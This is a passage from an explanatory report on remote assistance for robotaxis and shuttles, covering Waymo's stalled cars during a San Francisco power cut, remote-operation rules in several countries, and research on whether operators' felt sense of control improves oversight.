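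During those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and 62 ended with a manual retrieval, according to the figure KQED obtained. KQED's count of "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis" seems to refer to stops, which averaged nearly two per vehicle. Waymo points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion.

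City staff had trouble reaching Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline, with a 53-minute hold in at least one case.

An agent who saw one car at a time would have missed most of this. Each video would show a dark junction, and the agent would confirm that the car could cross. Suppose 20 agents each answer two requests a minute, and 44 requests arrive each minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a new request takes three minutes to reach an agent. The agents are still working at the same speed on equally easy questions, so they might feel completely in control of every car they help while the queue gets longer. Waymo's filing contains no account from the agents, so outsiders don't know how it felt to them.

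In ordinary conditions, Waymo's cars resolve most requests without an answer from a remote agent. But some of the cars at dark traffic signals did not move until an agent replied, and this happened when agents were slowest to respond.

The order in which agents help vehicles can also matter. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis in pictures of the jams were blocking others. If car A is stuck behind car B and both need help, helping A first achieves nothing. On A's camera, B might look like any other stationary car, but a map showing both requests would make it clear that B has to move first. Smith also speculates that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests could have added to the delays caused by the shortage of agents.

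These are good arguments for a fleet overview, but the people who need it may be managers rather than remote operators. Agents could clear individual cars to cross, while managers could suspend the service or call the fleet back to its depots. The vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the jams looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

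Waymo's remedies fit that view. The company now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that, with this information, cars at dark signals don't need to contact an agent. Both changes use fleet-wide information, but neither requires agents to see a map of the fleet.

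The alert would also have come fairly late in the December power cut. The first signals went dark five hours before the surge, and the suspension came 55 minutes after it, so the alert could have brought the suspension forward by 55 minutes at most. A manager with a live map of the power cut could have acted sooner. San Francisco's fire and emergency management departments have since recommended feeding their warnings about areas to avoid into Waymo's software, but at a hearing in March the company would not commit to doing so.

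A supervisor looking at a map of vehicles can also miss a shortage of operators. Zoox tracks how busy its operators are across its centres, and if they are overloaded it can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more operators or transfer work to another centre. With that workload data, a supervisor could spot a growing backlog even if every car on the map seemed to be in a sensible place.

### What the law expects of operators

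Under an ordinance in force since 1 March 2025, operators in Switzerland must monitor driverless vehicles in real time, which Waymo's agents don't do. Swiss operators must also be able to support a vehicle when it needs help and, in exceptional cases, to drive it. Two researchers who studied the minimum requirements for such systems, interviewed in Sauvain's *When no one is behind the wheel*, explain that an operator who takes manual control counts as the vehicle's driver under Article 35.

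The researchers distinguish five levels of remote operation. At the monitoring level, one person can oversee several vehicles, but someone assisting or driving can manage only one at a time. They also call for a clear division of roles between operators and dispatchers in large fleets. Having to monitor several vehicles is a practical reason to provide a fleet overview, whether or not the overview makes operators feel in control. It could also lead to unnecessary interventions like those in the Coventry experiment.

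In the Swiss tests of remote driving, delays of up to 850 milliseconds caused no significant loss of steering precision at speeds up to 6 kilometres an hour. Tesla's limit of 10 mph (about 16 kilometres an hour) is well above the speeds tested, and Tesla did not give Markey's office a figure for its delay.

German law requires the vehicle to check a technical supervisor's proposals, whereas the American companies describe similar checks as part of their own designs. Under British guidance from BSI, a Waymo agent who answers occasional questions would not be driving remotely, but a Swiss operator who had to stop a vehicle in an emergency might be.

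The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Missy Cummings, an engineer who worked on the drone-scheduling experiments, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed the need to regulate remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation.

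California's narrower rule requires companies, from 1 July 2026, to staff a telephone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. This should prevent another 53-minute wait. But San Francisco's deputy fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, and firefighters then have to do it themselves.

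## Whether felt control improves oversight

Tener and Lanir advise strengthening operators' feeling of control. This improves safety only if operators who feel more in control also supervise better, and nobody appears to have tested that with remote operators. The closest evidence comes from drivers in a simulator, lottery players, and people pressing buttons that had no effect.

### The case for a stronger feeling of control

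Two operators may have the same screen and the same powers, but one believes that her answers decide what the shuttles do, while the other believes that the software would cope whatever he did. The first has more reason to keep watching during quiet periods, to treat a bad outcome as her responsibility, and to act early when something looks wrong.

In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte and colleagues give some support to the idea that felt control improves oversight. They describe the sense of agency as a motive for action and a basis for moral and legal responsibility. Pagliari and colleagues add that people want to feel in charge of a system, and that operators who don't accept it may never delegate a task to it. An operator who distrusted the software's routes and drew every detour by hand would help fewer vehicles.

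Feeling in control may also be good for the operator. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes an experiment in which people with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide. Patients who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas had fewer symptoms and less anxiety, although the dial did nothing. Operators under strain might welcome a similar effect, but if a control that does nothing comforts them, they also have less reason to look for an effective one.

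### Staying at the task

*Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* (Studer, Geniole and colleagues, 2020) came close to isolating the effect of felt control. In the first experiment, 70 adults tried to light a bulb on a screen by pressing one of two buttons, neither of which affected the bulb. The bulb lit on 30%, 50% or 70% of trials, depending on the group, and people who saw it light more often thought they had more control over it.

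They then played for money, and the bulb now lit half the time for everyone. The payment for each success fell from ten cents to one cent, and players could stop whenever they liked. The group that had started at 70% played 169 rounds on average, the 50% group 159 and the 30% group 148. Players who rated their control 10 points higher on a 100-point scale played about 12 more rounds on average.

In the second experiment, 99 men competed against a fictitious opponent whose bulb lit more and more often. Men who had earlier seen their own bulb light on 75% of trials stayed in this losing contest about 18 rounds longer than men who had seen it light on 25%, and tended to leave with less money (p = 0.06). The men's ratings of control did not explain the difference (p = 0.41), so the early successes may have worked in some other way, such as by making them optimistic.

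These experiments somewhat support the idea that felt control prolongs effort, but the effort wasn't always worthwhile. An operator who has decided to wait at the roadblock and feels in charge might keep waiting past four minutes, when the detour has become the better choice. Playing another round is also different from staying alert through an hour in which nothing happens.

### Two ways to share a steering wheel

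People who feel in control might also step in sooner. George and colleagues tested this with the 24 drivers in their simulator. The car kept to 50 kilometres an hour and followed a recorded path past slower traffic and towards a motorcyclist. The driver could steer but not brake.

Each driver did four trials with each of two kinds of steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, so the driver could feel the automation pulling. In traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force. The driver then had full control, and the automation resumed steering only after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

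| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster by 1.33 standard deviations (p < 0.001) |
| Strongest force the driver used | Lower by 0.57 standard deviations (p < 0.001) |
| Shortest time to a collision | Longer by 0.35 standard deviations (p = 0.03) |
| Number of takeovers | Higher by 1.37 standard deviations (p < 0.001) |
| Rating of sufficient control | Higher, in an exploratory analysis |
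| Rating of responsibility | No significant difference |

Drivers therefore felt more in control with the kind of steering that also produced faster reactions. But once the analysis accounted for the kind of steering, higher ratings went with slower reactions. To see how both can be true, suppose a driver using shared control rates their control at 7 after reacting in 0.6 seconds and at 8 after reacting in 0.8 seconds. With traded control, the same driver gives a 4 after reacting in 1.4 seconds and a 5 after 1.6 seconds. Shared control has the higher ratings and the faster reactions, but within each kind of steering the higher rating follows the slower reaction. A designer could then use ratings to compare two kinds of control, but not to judge whether a driver was ready to act at a particular moment.

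The comparison between shared and traded control doesn't show that feeling in control made drivers faster. Shared control kept them physically involved, which could have produced both the feeling and the speed. The researchers also timed reactions differently, stopping the clock when the driver's force opposed the automation's under shared control, and when the driver took over under traded control. A driver holding the wheel steady under shared control might have registered a reaction before noticing the motorcyclist. Because every automated trial contained a failure, drivers also soon had good reason to expect one.

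Responsibility ratings were fairly high with both kinds of steering, and George and colleagues found no link between the ratings and how often drivers took over. They had told drivers that the automation might fail and that they needed to intervene, and they conclude that this was enough to make drivers take responsibility. If so, a company could make operators feel responsible by briefing them, without adding a display. But a study of 24 people could easily miss a modest difference, and some drivers' written answers did connect responsibility with control. One driver felt less responsible because the car could finish the manoeuvre unaided, and also when the wheel seemed to force them into a move.

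### Why these results transfer only partly

A remote assistant has no steering wheel pulling against their hands, usually joins after the vehicle has stopped, and depends on information relayed from the scene, as Mutzenich and colleagues note in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness*. The simulator drivers, by contrast, had been watching the same road since the start of the trial.

The measure of success also differs. A fraction of a second could decide whether the car hit the motorcyclist, but when a shuttle has stopped, choosing the right remedy matters much more than reacting quickly.

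Remote driving is closer to the simulator, although network delay would add a lag between turning the wheel and seeing the effect. The finding about responsibility might transfer more easily, because it seems to have depended more on what drivers were told than on how the wheel felt.

### Lottery tickets and the illusion of control

The main objection to raising felt control is that a display might make operators feel more in control without giving them any more power. The psychologist Ellen Langer named this error the illusion of control in 1975. In Langer's best-known experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. The 27 who had chosen their own ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it back, while the 26 who had been given one by the experimenter wanted $1.96.

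In another experiment, people learned their three lottery numbers either one at a time over several days or all at once. Langer then offered to exchange their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Clark and Wohl use this result to show that an illusion of control can lead people to turn down a better option.

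Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of choice. Clark and Wohl report that a team in Quebec struggled to reproduce it with coins and dice. A post on a statistics blog, *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, who failed to reproduce it in four experiments.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) then ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people who picked their own numbers for the roll of a die rated their chance of winning at 5.49 out of 9, and people who were assigned numbers rated it at 5.45. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50. In some later experiments, where a prize was hidden in one of several boxes, a minority thought their chosen box was more likely to win, but they had already favoured that box in ratings taken before the choice. Klusowski and colleagues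 suggest that Langer's office workers may simply have liked their player, or dreaded seeing the ticket win after selling it.

Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself changes very little, but point out that Langer also identified other causes, such as involvement and familiarity. A related effect, in which early wins make people think they can predict chance events such as coin tosses, has replicated somewhat better. FORRT's replication database entry, *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, lists one successful replication, with a smaller effect than expected, and one mixed result.

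Letting an operator choose between two equally good detours therefore seems unlikely, by itself, to make them overconfident about the one they picked. But Klusowski and colleagues asked people how likely they thought they were to win, not whether they felt or judged that they had caused an event, so their results don't contradict the laboratory experiments in which people with a choice reported more control.

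### Controls that do nothing

Some real controls have no effect. On slot machines with a button for stopping the reels, the result is already fixed when the reels start to spin, but Clark and Wohl report that many gamblers feel they caused a win by pressing the button. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* gives the examples of office thermostats and buttons at pre-programmed pedestrian crossings.

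*The illusion of control* (2018), by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, tested a slider that supposedly filtered a Twitter feed by popularity. The slider raised people's satisfaction whether it worked or shuffled the posts at random, with the random version adding about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed did not match their expectations, users often held themselves responsible.

The effect was much smaller in a later study. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested working and fake sliders on 762 people drawn from a random sample of US households. They estimated that having a setting increased satisfaction by only 0.13 points on the seven-point scale, partly because most people ignored it. Of the 226 people who had the fake slider, 64 used it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose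 from 8% to 12%. People who saw a slider but left it alone felt no more in control than people without one. However, participants chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure.

On this evidence, adding a fake control does little to make people feel in control, and a control they don't use has no effect on that feeling. That would count against a "Reroute" button that an operator rarely presses, but it doesn't settle how a map affects operators, because they may value a map for what they learn from it.

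A control that works can also create an illusion. The automation in George and colleagues' simulator followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver, but drivers felt that it understood them better when its steering clashed less with theirs (a slope of −0.34, p = 0.001). A remote operator whose suggestions usually matched the shuttle's plan might get the same impression, and discover only in an unusual case that their suggestions had no effect.

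### Learning from vehicles that nobody helped

People reliably overestimate their control in tasks where they act repeatedly and the outcome they want is common. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* describes an experiment in which 49 gamblers and 51 other people decided whether to give fictitious patients a medicine that did not work. Both groups believed it worked, and this belief was stronger among people who gave it more often (r = 0.418).

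A person who always acts never sees what would have happened otherwise. To find out whether an action helps, they need both parts of this subtraction:

effect of acting = share of good outcomes after acting − share of good outcomes without acting

Suppose that 90% of stopped shuttles start moving again within two minutes, whatever the operator does. An operator who intervenes in 80 stops out of 100 sees 72 shuttles recover afterwards. Of the 20 left alone, 18 recover too. The recovery rate is 90% either way, so intervening has no effect. But the operator has watched 72 apparent successes and may have been too busy to notice the other 18 recoveries. An operator who intervened in every stop would have no stops without intervention to compare against. Either operator could come to feel very much in control by intervening unnecessarily, and that feeling would then encourage more unnecessary interventions.

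A fleet overview could correct this by keeping a record of vehicles that recovered without help. Operators who saw this record might feel less in control but supervise better. Researchers who judged the display only by felt control would then reject it.

People can also underestimate their control. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, gave people varying amounts of control over the colour of a screen. According to the summary by Collins (2016) in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, people overestimated their control when their mouse clicks worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it when the clicks worked 85% of the time, and judged it correctly at 100%. Earlier studies had mostly given people no control, so the only possible error was to overestimate it.

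Gino handled all the data for that paper, and other researchers have questioned the data in some of Gino's other work. On the website Many Co-Authors, Moore reports never having had access to the raw data, but says a direct replication of one of the three studies largely confirmed it. If the pattern is right, remote assistants whose vehicles accept most but not all of their suggestions might underrate their influence, and would need a stronger sense of control to judge it accurately.

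In at least one profession, an accurate sense of control seems to go with good work. *Trading on illusions* reports that, among 107 traders at four organisations, those more prone to the illusion of control had lower ratings from their managers and lower pay. The study can't show that the illusion caused this, and chance plays a far larger part in a trader's work than in a shuttle operator's.

### Four combinations of felt and actual control

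*Rethinking personhood and agency* notes that people can feel in control when they are not, and can lack that feeling even when they play a central part in causing an event. Each combination of felt and actual control can lead to a different mistake in remote operation.

| Felt control | Actual control | Example | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | An operator with three shuttles can stop or reroute any of them | Intervening when a shuttle would have recovered alone |
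| High | Low | An operator confirms a detour and sees "Rerouting", but the shuttle rejects the route | Moving on to the next request and leaving the shuttle stuck |
| Low | High | An agent gives a one-word answer and the car acts on it, as in the school bus case in Austin | Answering quickly without checking |
| Low | Low | A remote driver loses the connection and knows it | Giving up when a call to the police or a roadside crew could still help |

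Raising felt control could help the agent who answers too quickly, if it made them realise how much depends on their answer. It could also encourage the driver with the lost connection to try the telephone. But it would make the mistakes in the top two rows more likely. The operator whose detour the shuttle rejected needs a message such as "Route rejected: still stopped", which would lower felt control and prompt them to try something else.

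These examples are plausible but untested. Operators can move between rows within seconds. For example, the remote driver left the top row when the network failed.

### What meaningful human control requires

Some philosophers and engineers ask whether control over an automated system is meaningful, regardless of how much control its operator feels. George and colleagues explain that meaningful human control has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, and the tracing condition requires that responsibility for that behaviour can be traced to at least one person.

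Suppose the shuttle company wants to avoid stranding people at stops, but the software chooses routes based only on the shuttle's arrival time. The shuttle would fail the tracking condition even if an operator confirmed every detour. It would also fail the tracing condition if the operator had no way of knowing about the three people waiting and nobody else had accepted responsibility for them. The relevant person could also be a dispatcher, manager or regulator who set the rule that the shuttle followed.

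Later work turned these conditions into four practical properties. The system should operate only within limits that people have defined, including moral ones. People and the automation should have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other. People should have the ability and authority to control the outcome. The automation's actions should be linked to someone who is aware of their responsibility. George and colleagues based their questions on the last three, but they acknowledge that feeling in control doesn't show that a driver has met the conditions.

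Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a more direct test for the person doing the supervising. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective only if they have all of the following:

- **Power to act:** they can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Adequate knowledge:** they know enough about the risk, their options and the likely results.
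- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action, carry it out and keep their attention on the job.
- **Suitable intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their proper weight.

Felt control isn't on the list. It could still matter indirectly, since a person who believes their work makes a difference may find it easier to pay attention and care. But feeling in control can't make up for a lack of power or knowledge. Sterz and colleagues say that "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, don't count as power.

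### Responsibility without power

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. By that standard, an operator isn't responsible for a stuck shuttle if the shuttle rejected every route the operator proposed, or if the operator had half a second to stop it. Yet the control centre's log might record only that the operator pressed "Confirm" at 10:04.

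The operator might accept the blame anyway. The users of the fake slider often took responsibility for its failures, and the simulator drivers felt responsible after being told they were. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that companies use the idea of remote assistance to dodge accountability for removing safety drivers too early. If he is right, making operators feel more in control could help a company shift blame onto them. A fairer log would record what the vehicle did with each command and what the operator could see at the time.

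Holding people accountable doesn't always make them more willing to intervene, either. Sterz and colleagues raise the possibility that someone who has to file a report after overriding a system might leave a bad decision alone for fear of being unable to explain the override. This would be easy to check in a control centre that requires a report for a safety stop but not for letting the vehicle continue.

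### What a display can supply

A route-impact display can help most with the knowledge condition. An operator needs to know what each possible intervention will result in, and Sterz and colleagues list "what-if" analysis among the ways to make a system understandable. A fleet overview adds knowledge about the other vehicles.

Either display can make an operator's existing commands more useful, but neither adds a new one. If the overview shows the closed street before the next shuttle turns into it, an operator with authority over that shuttle can send it another way. Without that authority, the operator can't use the overview to keep the shuttle from getting stuck.

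An operator's self-control depends more on the job than on the display. Sterz and colleagues use the supervision of a fleet of autonomous vehicles as an example of work so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. A map showing twenty vehicles on their usual routes might not help much, and operators could need shorter shifts or a mix of tasks. When several shuttles stop at once, the operator instead has too much to attend to.

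Although a display can't give operators suitable intentions, it can lead them to pursue the wrong goal. If the preview shows minutes saved for the vehicle but leaves out the people at the skipped stop, a conscientious operator may reduce the vehicle's delay when the delay to those people matters more. Sterz and colleagues also warn that people in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel needed. Such operators would intervene unnecessarily because they wanted to feel in control, and an overview would give them more vehicles to interfere with.

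### Better screens or fewer vehicles

In their 2026 review, *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and two colleagues dispute the assumption that remote operators can easily replace in-vehicle safety drivers. They argue that remote work is a fundamentally different task, with poorer situation awareness, higher workload and less capacity to intervene in time. They match these limits to the tasks companies propose for remote operators, and discuss which roles the industry should develop and which it should restrict or avoid. They want the debate to move from whether remote operation is possible to under what conditions it is appropriate.

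One reply is that better displays and better jobs can remove some of these limits. Some evidence comes from Bogg and Birrell, whose visual alert seemed to reduce unnecessary interventions but also discouraged action in cases that may have needed it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research into what makes work satisfying, recommends interfaces that help people master the task and see their contribution as meaningful. It argues that a motivating job could make operators more likely to have suitable intentions. The advice is reasonable, but workshops can't show that operators with such an interface would miss fewer stranded vehicles.

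Design can address some of the review's concerns better than others. A route-impact display could improve an operator's understanding, and a good queue could reduce task switching, but neither would shorten the network delay or increase the total time an operator has.

The number of vehicles one person can supervise also depends on how often the vehicles need help. At the rate in the Coventry experiment, every 20 seconds one of 30 vehicles would make a stop that might tempt a person to intervene. The average response there took 13 seconds, which would leave about seven seconds to deal with each stop, and no display could make that workable. If each vehicle made such a stop only once every two hours, the operator would have four minutes for each, enough to read a preview and check the result.

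If a company's vehicles keep improving, it can therefore reasonably expect to need fewer operators per vehicle. But as requests become rarer, the work becomes more like the dull job that Sterz and colleagues describe, and operators get less practice for emergencies such as a power cut that stops half the fleet.
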